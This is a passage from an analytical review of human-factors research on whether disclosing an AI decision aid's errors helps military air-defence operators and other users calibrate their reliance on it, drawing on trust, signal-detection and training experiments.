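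The adviser's error lowered trust in the adviser, and the loss was not significantly smaller when an AI caught the mistake. Seeing the AI catch it also did not raise trust in the AI. Together, these results suggest that seeing an error corrected does not generally reassure people. However, the AI was always right and disclosed no faults of its own, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about an aid that discloses its errors.

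A simple, direct test of false reassurance would be to build an aid with two unrelated faults and tell half the participants about one of them. If the effect is real, the informed participants should accept more of the errors caused by the other fault than those told about neither. Until someone runs such a test, false reassurance is a plausible risk of unknown size.

### Whether better design answers the objection

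Supporters of disclosure reply that these failures come from poor design, which gave operators too much information, or gave it in the wrong form or at the wrong moment. Some experiments support this reply. Du and colleagues found that people's scores depended on which accuracy figures they received, and Neyedli and colleagues found that the placement of a reliability display affected how well people used it. Both studies compared formats directly, so they could have found that format made no difference.

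The reply is much weaker when it comes after a disappointing result. Lehman suggests that the joystick task left students too busy to use the explanations. Knocton and colleagues suggest that different figures might have worked better. Either suggestion may be correct, but if every failure is blamed on the format, no experiment could count against disclosure.

The reply can be tested only if those who make it identify the design flaw and predict what will happen once it is corrected. The convoy experiments show that this is possible. If showing the report's age did harm by overloading people, their workload should have risen. Wright and colleagues predicted that it would, but it did not. If the harm came from ambiguity, people who learned how far to discount an old report should do at least as well as people who saw only the reason. Neither experiment included such a group. If people with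 clear instructions still accepted 2.65 wrong suggestions out of 6, ambiguity would be a poor explanation, and designers would have good reason to remove the report's age from the display.

Critics of disclosure also have to say in advance how much information is too much. Otherwise, they can blame any bad result on "too much information". Wright and colleagues predicted beforehand that people would accept more wrong suggestions once they saw the age of the report. Their first experiment supported the prediction. The second found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

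The main problem with a general warning is that it does not show operators which label to doubt. Larger type or a new position might make them more cautious but would not solve this. The warning could appear only on doubtful tracks, but it would then be a specific disclosure, and the aid would need some way to recognise those tracks. Better presentation also cannot reveal a fault that nobody has found. Developers could list the conditions they have not tested, which might discourage operators from treating the known faults as a complete list, though that effect would also need testing.

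An armed force also has to judge the display it will use, even if a better one might be possible. It could compare crews using the aid with the proposed disclosure to crews using it without, in exercises run at the speed of a real engagement. To detect false reassurance, the exercises would have to include failures that the disclosure does not mention.

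## Which measure decides the question: trust, reliance or correct decisions

When an exercise compares crews with and without a disclosure, the choice of measure can determine which group seems to do better, because the same change in behaviour can look like an improvement on one measure and a setback on another. Much of the disagreement between the four views comes from this choice. Most experiments on trust repair collected questionnaire ratings. Dzindolet and colleagues measured both trust and reliance, Yin and colleagues counted how often people switched to a model's answer, and Wright and colleagues counted the wrong suggestions that people accepted.

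### One aid and 100 cases

Suppose an aid gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases and is right in 80. Because there are only two possible answers, an operator who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. The table uses invented acceptance rates.

| | Right advice accepted, of 80 | Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | All advice accepted | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 72 | 18 | 90% | 72 + 2 = 74 |
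| General warning | 64 | 16 | 80% | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| Specific disclosure | 72 | 10 | 82% | 72 + 10 = 82 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

The general warning cuts the share of all advice the operator accepts from 90% to 80%, and their correct decisions fall from 74 to 68. They accept two fewer wrong answers but reject eight more right ones. The new acceptance rate still looks like good calibration because it equals the aid's accuracy, a match researchers call "probability matching" (Patton, 2023, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*).

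Specific disclosure changes only how the operator responds to wrong advice. The operator still accepts 90% of the correct advice but now accepts only half of the wrong advice, and makes 82 correct decisions. Of the three operators, only this one makes more correct decisions than a person who accepts all the advice.

An average acceptance rate can't show whether an operator is well calibrated. If 20 of a system's 100 answers are wrong, an operator who accepts 80 answers will decide correctly 100 times if they reject exactly the wrong ones, but only 60 times if they accept all the wrong ones. An average trust rating is even less informative because it doesn't record what the operator did.

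Selective reliance, the gap between the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice an operator accepts, does separate the three operators. The gap is zero without disclosure and after the warning, and 40 percentage points after the specific disclosure. However, a wide gap does not guarantee good results. An operator who accepts 50% of the right advice and 5% of the wrong has a gap of 45 points but makes only 59 correct decisions. Researchers need to know both how well operators tell right advice from wrong and whether they accept enough of the right advice.

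### Acceptance and switching rates

Many experiments do not report enough to answer either question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their first answer after seeing its advice. Neither rate separates cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

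Agreement rates also include cases where the person would have given the same answer alone. To avoid this, newer studies such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) ask people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and count only the cases where the two differ. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

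Asking operators for their own answer before showing them the label makes the measurement cleaner but changes the task, since the air-defence operator sees the label before deciding. Studies differ on whether the order matters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered first were about as accurate as those who saw the AI's prediction straight away. The camouflaged-soldier experiments suggested that the order matters a great deal, so a study meant to apply to the console should show the label first. It could then use a group working without the aid to estimate how often operators would have reached the same answer by themselves.

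### Telling right advice from wrong

Signal detection theory, which the Canadian researchers used to study how soldiers told enemies from friends, can also describe how people tell right advice from wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating the oversight of AI in this way. Let H be the share of right advice that an operator accepts, and F the share of wrong advice. Then:

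sensitivity: d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. A sensitivity of zero means the operator cannot tell good advice from bad. A negative bias means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive bias means they lean towards rejecting it.

In the 100-case example, sensitivity is zero both without disclosure and after the general warning. The warning only moves the bias from −1.28 to −0.84, so the operator becomes less willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong. Specific disclosure raises sensitivity to 1.28, with a bias of −0.64.

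Like the best threshold for firing, the best bias depends on how common each case is and how much harm each error does. If the aid is right 80% of the time and both errors are equally harmful, the operator should reject advice only when the other evidence is more than four times as likely to occur when the advice is wrong as when it is right. By this standard, even the operator with specific disclosure rejects advice slightly too often. With the same sensitivity, the best they could do is accept about 96% of the right advice and 67% of the wrong, which would give 83 correct decisions in 100. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly defines overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

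People seem barely able to tell good AI advice from bad, and too reluctant to take it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those averages imply a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a bias of about +0.6 towards rejecting advice. In the datasets that included explanations of the advice, the explanations had no consistent effect on either measure.

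If an operator is right 70% of the time, an aid is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right in 56 of 100 cases. At the rates above, the operator also keeps the right answer in 11 cases where the aid is wrong and adopts the aid's right answer in 8 cases where the operator was initially wrong. That makes 75 correct decisions, more than the operator would make alone but fewer than the aid would.

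If the goal is correct decisions, there are also alternatives to disclosure. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which one person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks any tie without seeing the AI's advice. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and nobody had to judge whether to trust the AI. But it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and an air-defence crew may not have another person available or enough time.

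Guo and colleagues measure the same two problems as losses. "Reliance loss" is what people lose by accepting too much or too little advice overall, and "discrimination loss" is what they lose by accepting it in the wrong cases. Suppose, for simplicity, that a perfect operator could spot every error in the 100-case example. Without disclosure, the operator accepts 90 answers. An operator who accepts that many can make at most 90 correct decisions, so reliance loss is 10 decisions and discrimination loss is another 16. After the warning, reliance loss is zero and discrimination loss is 32. A researcher who looked only at the level of reliance would think the warning had solved the problem, even though the total loss rose from 26 decisions to 32.

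This distinction can change what researchers conclude from an experiment. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help people with law-school test questions because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did accept too much advice, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy led to less discrimination loss than seeing a heatmap that explained its answers, even though the accuracy figure was the same for every review. That result is surprising but hard to generalise, because the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51%, so the best policy was close to accepting all of the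 AI's advice.

### What each error costs

Joint accuracy, the share of correct decisions, counts all errors equally. In the 100-case example, the operator rejects 8 right answers and accepts 18 wrong ones without disclosure, and rejects 16 right answers and accepts 16 wrong ones after the general warning. The warning makes results worse if both kinds of error are equally harmful, but improves them if accepting wrong advice is more than four times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

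This does little to strengthen the case for the warning. At a ratio of five to one, losses from errors total 98 units without disclosure, 96 after the warning and 58 with specific disclosure, while an operator who rejected all the aid's advice would lose 80. The warning helps an operator who cannot tell good advice from bad only by moving them towards ignoring the aid.

At the air-defence console, the harm from an error also depends on whether the wrong label is "hostile" or "clear". Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of label separately and calculate the total harm over a range of plausible ratios between the harms, since no agreed ratio exists. Some comparisons come out the same at any ratio. In the example, specific disclosure is always better than no disclosure because the operator rejects the same amount of right advice and accepts less wrong advice.

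### Trust questionnaires and the 2026 aviator study

Trust questionnaires are cheap and interrupt the task little, which probably explains some of their popularity. Jian and colleagues published the most widely cited one, a 12-item checklist, in 2000. It asks people to rate both their trust and their distrust of a system on seven-point scales. The scores do not correspond to levels of performance. A researcher can compare an aid that is right 80% of the time with an operator who accepts 80% of its advice, though the comparison may be misleading, but no score on the checklist is equivalent to 80%. Ratings can also differ little between groups, as in the skin-lesion study.

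In the study by Ranes and colleagues for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, trust ratings did not predict how long aviators left their automation on. The 17 aviators averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, and each completed four five-minute trials. They could switch the automation on unprompted, and the simulator prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. They filled in a questionnaire about automation in general before the trials and the 12-item checklist after each one.

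Aviators who trusted automation in general also trusted this system more. Each extra point on the questionnaire about general trust was associated with 1.38 more points on the checklist about trust in this system (p = 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). But there was no sign that either score predicted whether aviators switched the system on unprompted or followed a prompt (p-values from 0.39 to 0.99).

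The task and the workload did predict whether aviators used the automation. Out of 68 opportunities for each task, they switched it on unprompted 59 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for communications and 24 times for monitoring systems. Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when they were busy, with workload ratings averaging 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not. Using automation for 10% more of the time was associated with a task score about 1.06 points higher, though the work did not feel any easier.

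With 17 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The study would therefore probably have missed a correlation of 0.15, the average Patton found between trust and use in earlier research. A study would need about 350 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. The individual correlations Patton averaged ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and some came from groups of only six people. At the average of 0.15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in use, so trust would be little help in predicting what one operator will do.

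The aviator study did not test any disclosures, so it does not show which ones work. It also measured how much aviators used the automation but not whether they used it selectively. Leaving it on longer improved scores on average, but an aviator who switched it off whenever it was failing might have done better.

Trust ratings may predict reliance poorly partly because they leave out operators' confidence in themselves. In Patton's own experiments, people running a simulated warehouse or looking for hostile ships used automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their self-confidence. This fits Dzindolet and colleagues' proposal that people compare the aid's reliability with their own. Trust may also have more influence on how closely people watch a system than on whether they use it. In a few small eye-tracking studies, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between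 trust and monitoring, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less.

Trust and belief are still worth measuring to find out why a disclosure failed. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that feedback can fail to change what people say they believe, change it too little, or change it without changing their reliance. If operators never believed an error rate, the developer might need to present it differently. If they believed it but acted as before, they may not have known what to do about it.

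### An objection to trust as a target

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and argue that researchers should stop treating calibrated trust as the general aim of AI assistance. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is hurt. The hiker's trust was well calibrated, but the question left out options that might have been better than either path, such as waiting, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker.

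Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction between "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, and "large-world" problems, in which they are not. Calibration assumes that someone can say whether the AI's output was correct, that this standard stays the same and that the decision itself is fixed. Benk and Sokol think these assumptions suit well-defined tasks, but that researchers have applied them to medicine, law and finance without checking whether they hold there.

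A correct label does not guarantee a correct decision. A crew that correctly labels an aircraft as military still has to decide whether to fire, call it on the radio or wait for a second radar. Operators may also respond to a disclosed weakness by asking for more information, which may be the most useful effect of disclosure. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" would not record this response.

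However, the objection applies to selective reliance and joint accuracy as much as to trust, since they also require a known right answer. Benk and Sokol accept this, and say that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only once the decision problem is settled. For labelling aircraft, the problem is largely settled, because an aircraft is either hostile or friendly and the researchers running an exercise know which. The objection therefore gives little reason to abandon these measures for labelling, although it limits what a good score can show about the decision to fire.

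It is also unclear what would replace them. Benk and Sokol suggest judging how people reached a decision, by asking whether they considered suitable goals and strategies, but they offer no scale or data. They acknowledge that few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound the process. They also say they do not consider trust irrelevant. Their point is strongest as advice to give operators more options in experiments and record which ones they use.

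### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment would randomly assign operators to receive no error information, a general warning, an overall accuracy figure, an explanation of why the aid errs, or a description of the conditions in which it fails. Without random assignment, the groups might differ only because more careful operators had sought out the information. All the groups would see the same tracks and labels, and the researchers would know what every aircraft was.

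The four views predict different results. If explaining errors keeps operators using a good aid, operators given the explanation should accept more right advice after the first visible error than the others. Repeating the experiment with a poor aid would show how much harm the same explanation can do. If specific information teaches operators when to rely on the aid, it should raise their sensitivity, mainly on tracks that meet the described conditions. If experience matters more than disclosure, the groups should become more alike as operators find out what each aircraft was. If disclosure can do harm, operators who receive it should decide more slowly, reject more right advice, or accept more errors that it did not mention.

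Researchers could also check whether operators made correct decisions for the right reason. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants had to say whether the aid's information was accurate and whether they accepted its plan. Accepting a good plan counted as a success only if they also judged the information correctly. This made it harder to score well by accepting every plan.

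Trained operators are hard to recruit. In the review of 22 experiments, 20 used members of the public or other novices, and seven used a simulated AI. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues tested 22 US Army drone operators with a target-identification aid that was right 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. They had planned for 34 operators, enough to detect a difference in trust of one standard deviation. The difference they found was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and neither trust questionnaire distinguished the groups. Detecting even a difference of a fifth would take nearly 800 operators.

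The closest experiment is probably McGuirl and Sarter's study of in-flight icing, which used instructor pilots in a moving simulator and counted stalls. But it had no group without disclosure, and its system was wrong too often to show what happens when failures are rare. Simulators also can't make operators fear for their lives, but an armed force could raise the stakes by counting the results towards a crew's qualification.

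Rare failures are hard to measure this way because each operator will meet very few. An operator who faces two wrong labels and rejects both has an F of zero, and the formula then gives an infinite sensitivity. The usual correction adds half a case to the number accepted and one to the total, which turns zero out of two into 17%, but an estimate from two cases is still very rough. A better test would give every operator the same rare failure late in the exercise and compare how many in each group accept the wrong label.

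The number of operators needed would then depend on how well the disclosure works. If it cut acceptance of that label from 90% to 50%, as in the 100-case example, about 20 operators in each group would probably be enough to detect the change. If it cut acceptance only to 80%, the experiment would need about 200 in each group. A school that trained 100 operators a year could test for the larger drop within a year, but would need four years to test for the smaller one.

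## Whether training changes how operators use disclosed information

An armed force can also train its operators to use the disclosures it gives them. Most of the experiments so far used students or members of the public, who may have known little about how automated systems fail or how to use an error rate. If training helps people use the same information better, those experiments understate what disclosure could achieve with trained air-defence operators.

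Training might teach operators how AI works in general, improve their own ability to identify aircraft, or give them practice with an aid that sometimes fails. The main military study found that cadets and civilians responded differently to an aid, but it can't show whether training caused the difference or, if so, which kind. Smaller experiments that varied people's experience of failures provide clearer evidence.

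### A description of the aid's testing

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to a short statement about an aid's development. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They began with five untimed practice rounds with feedback. In each of the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

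Each recommendation came with a statement that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was "still undergoing testing". These descriptions are a weak form of disclosure because they suggest how reliable the adviser is but don't include an error rate or identify when it fails.

The better description had very little effect. Among people advised by the AI, it raised the share of answers they changed by 1.7 percentage points. Overall, participants changed about 23% of their answers. The researchers made recommendations right or wrong at random, so about half would have matched the participant's first answer and given no reason to change it. When the recommendation differed from the first answer, the effect was probably about 3.5 points, which is still small.

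Some participants did respond to the description. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time on the advice of the well-tested AI and 16% on the advice of the other. Those with poor scores treated the two about equally. People who can't identify an aircraft themselves may accept advice from either AI, while those who can identify it must choose between two plausible answers, so information about the AI is more useful to them.

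Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI applications. After controlling for other characteristics, the predicted chance that a participant would change an answer on the AI's advice rose from 20% at the lowest score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short course on AI could make operators defer to an aid more, and only a longer one would make them more cautious.

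The fall at the upper end of the curve is less certain than it looks. Judging by the published coefficients, 16% is the prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, and the same equation predicts about 19% at 0.9. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve is also based on different people measured at one time, so it does not show how one person would change during a course.

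Some changed answers were improvements, since half the recommendations were right. Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at changes that either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This result is more encouraging for training than the curve, because it reflects which advice people followed and not just how much.

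### West Point cadets and young civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought the difference could go either way, because officers under pressure to decide quickly might rely too much on an aid, but West Point also teaches all its cadets about military technology, decision-making and working with AI.

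| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still under test | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

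The last three rows cover only the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser as for the other, while the civilians barely distinguished between them. It made little difference to cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to evidence of reliability, which operators must do if disclosure is to work at all. (The paper's summary tables put the overall rates of changed answers at 14% and 23%, about twice the rates in its text, so the contrast between the descriptions is more dependable than the exact percentages.)

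Cadets also followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, on 3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because they include trials on which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to reject correct advice less often too, but found almost no difference. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the last row probably includes many cases in which the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Otherwise, if about half the AI's advice was right, as the design implies, a figure of 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected roughly nine in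 ten correct recommendations. Cadets were probably right at the start more often, so they could have been more willing to accept corrections even though the totals were similar.

### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited to the survey completed it. Cadets were more likely than the civilians to be men (72% against 43%) and to be studying science or engineering (59% against 36%). The civilians also came from nine countries.

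The two surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and many students became familiar with chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has probably changed little. This reply is more convincing about people's ability to do the task than about their willingness to take a machine's advice. Surveying civilian students in 2025 as well would have removed the problem.

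The gap in skill is harder to dismiss. The civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. Suppose both groups thought the aid was right 70% of the time and that its errors were independent of their own. When the aid contradicted them, a typical civilian should have put the chance that it was right at 68%, and a typical cadet at 41%. Both would be using the aid sensibly, but the civilian would follow more of its wrong advice. Skill could also explain why cadets heeded the description, since the best scorers in the nine-country survey did the same.

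The difference between cadets and civilians remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. However, five practice rounds measure skill poorly. Luck alone would produce about three-quarters of the variation in the civilians' scores, so the adjustment probably removed only a small part of skill's effect.

General knowledge of AI is a weaker explanation. In the same analysis, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice, much as aviators' trust ratings did not predict their use of automation. Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets, who averaged 0.41 on the background index against the civilians' 0.25, are further along the curve towards good calibration. But the curve's equation peaks at about 0.42 and predicts nearly the same rate of changed answers for both groups, about 25% and 24%. The unadjusted averages, which peak at around 0.2, fit the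 argument better. Even so, the curve gives little reason to expect a gap as large as the one between cadets and civilians.

The experiment also can't show that heeding the description was good judgment. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the other, so paying attention to the label could not make anyone more accurate. Neither adviser was better than a coin toss, so a cadet who was right 77% of the time would also have been right in 77% of disagreements. Changing an answer would therefore usually have made it wrong. Participants had no way of knowing this, and if the descriptions had been honest, the cadets' response would probably have helped them.

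### Practising with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), a study by researchers in Berlin, compared a warning with practice. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and other readings, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds.

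All the students learned that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During training, half worked with an aid that detected all ten faults. For the other half, the aid silently missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told the students afterwards how well they had detected the faults. Everyone then worked with the aid for another 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

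| | Warning only | Warning and practice with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Practice made a large difference to how students handled the first fault the system missed, even though only 23 students provided usable data. By the second, the students who had received only the warning did nearly as well, because they had learned from the first miss what the others had learned in practice. The first miss does no harm in a simulation, but at the air-defence console it could be an attacking aircraft.

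The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. Practice with missed aircraft may therefore do little to help an operator question a wrong "hostile" label, so an exercise would have to include both kinds of error.

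Bahner and colleagues regard it as a good sign when operators doubt only the function of the aid that failed, because they will keep using its other functions. Lee and See call this specificity. It is useful if training has covered every important way the aid can fail, but dangerous otherwise.

The experiment does not show that practice is better than specific disclosure. The warning told participants only that failures might occur, whereas practice showed them that the aid could stay silent during a fault, and roughly how often. Telling participants that it missed two faults in ten might have had some of the same effect, but no group was told this.

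In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested the effect of wrong diagnoses in a larger experiment with a newer version of the simulation. They randomly assigned 88 engineering students to four groups and told them all that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis before confirming it. For half the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, depending on the group, followed by a wrong one.

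Of the students who had not seen an earlier failure, 20.4% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. There were only 11 such errors (nine and two), so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The error rate did not differ significantly between students who had received 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and those who had received 20. In the groups that worked longest, students who had seen the early failure also checked 97% of the relevant readings throughout, compared with 92% for those who had not. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid performed well, but never reached the other group's level.

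One early failure therefore had a lasting effect on people who had all received the same warning. This supports the view that operators learn more from what they see than from what they are told. It also suggests that instructors could take advantage of lasting first impressions by making sure every trainee sees the aid fail early.

Checking more is not always enough, though. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to reject it. Four of the five seemed to have gone through their usual checks without taking in what the readings showed. A rule that operators must check the radar data before accepting a label could have the same result, so training would need to test whether operators can say what the data showed.

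Skill at the underlying task probably matters too. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid before taking part. They checked nearly all the relevant readings, and only one in eight followed the wrong diagnosis. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study, who practised by hand but took no such test, checked about 60% of the readings, and three-quarters followed the wrong diagnosis. The two versions of the simulation differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

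*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the wider research and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. The Berlin results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since practice with failures made errors much rarer in both experiments, but some people who had practised still made them.

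Practice with an aid that is usually right may also help. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which some novices had an AI's help while they were learning. When they later used the AI, they were better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice than novices who had trained without it. They rejected right advice less often. They also overruled more wrong advice when the researchers counted the AI as calling a case malignant only at 95% confidence or above, but the researchers found no difference when they analyzed the results with another cut-off. The novices who had trained with the AI were also slightly better calibrated when they worked without it, so they had probably learned something about diagnosis as well as about the AI.

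Teaching people about AI may be less useful than teaching them how to apply what they learn. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends teaching practical habits of questioning and checking alongside facts about AI, because pupils who can evaluate an explanation elsewhere may not do so when an answer sounds fluent and confident. It also recommends judging such courses by what pupils do, not only by what they report. An armed force should judge its training the same way, since an operator could pass a written test on error rates and still accept every label the system produces.

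### What experienced operators do with the information

People get far more practice on the job than in a few hours in a laboratory, but the effects of that practice are hard to separate from the other ways experienced people differ. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, studied 60 command-and-control teams, each with a human operator and two software agents. The teams detected and responded to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. Teams with experienced operators accepted significantly fewer inappropriate recommendations from the agents.

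Knowing how reliable the agents were also affected how well teams performed and how well operators corrected inappropriate recommendations. Fan and colleagues conclude that operators make better decisions with even a minimal basis for judging when to trust an agent. This supports disclosure in a military task. But the finding that experience and information both help does not show that experienced operators get more out of the information. They might reject a bad recommendation simply because they know what a real threat looks like.

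Experience may not fully protect radiologists from an AI system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

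| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. But even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of those mammograms. The run of ten correct suggestions may have contributed to these errors, because the radiologists didn't see the kind of early failure that protected Reichenbach and colleagues' students. Experience also doesn't protect against every kind of error. For example, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook problems that the automation had failed to flag.

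The advantage of expertise may also depend on what the display shows. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, tutors got 66% of their answers wrong and the public got 76% wrong. Tutors also did better than the public when the display highlighted relevant passages, with or without the AI's reasoning. When it showed the reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. A plausible argument may lead experts to assess the argument instead of the case. But the tutors and the public were different kinds of people to begin with, and the lack of a significant difference in one condition does not prove that the reasoning removed the tutors' advantage.

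### Testing training and disclosure together

To find out whether training changes how operators use disclosed information, researchers would have to vary both training and disclosure in one experiment. They could randomly assign half the operators to practise with the aid's typical failures and the other half to spend the same time with an aid that makes no mistakes. Within each half, they could then tell some operators but not others the conditions in which the aid fails. The disclosure would have to be true so that operators who heeded it could make more correct decisions, which is the main thing missing from the West Point survey.

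Such an experiment would need about 500 operators, 125 in each of the four groups, to detect whether practice changes the effect of disclosure. This estimate assumes that disclosure cuts acceptance of a particular wrong label from 90% to 70% among operators without practice, and from 90% to 50% among those with practice. The organisers of the West Point survey invited slightly more than 500 cadets, but fewer than half that number completed it.

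West Point could answer a narrower question with fewer people. The cadets in the survey were all taking the same compulsory course, so the academy could randomly choose which classes learn to work with a decision aid before a test and which learn afterwards. Both groups would have passed the same selection process and would take the test in the same month. Any difference beyond chance would then come from the teaching, but the teaching might have improved the cadets' aircraft identification rather than their use of the aid. The researchers could check this by measuring each cadet's unaided accuracy over many more than five rounds.

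The test should include a kind of failure that the training left out, because Bahner and colleagues found no carry-over from one kind to another. It should also take place some weeks after the training, since the Berlin experiments tested people within hours of seeing a failure and operators may go months between failures. If practised operators did equally well with and without the disclosure, an armed force could focus on exercises. If they did better only with the disclosure, the force would need both, and would have to repeat the practice whenever an update changed how the aid fails.

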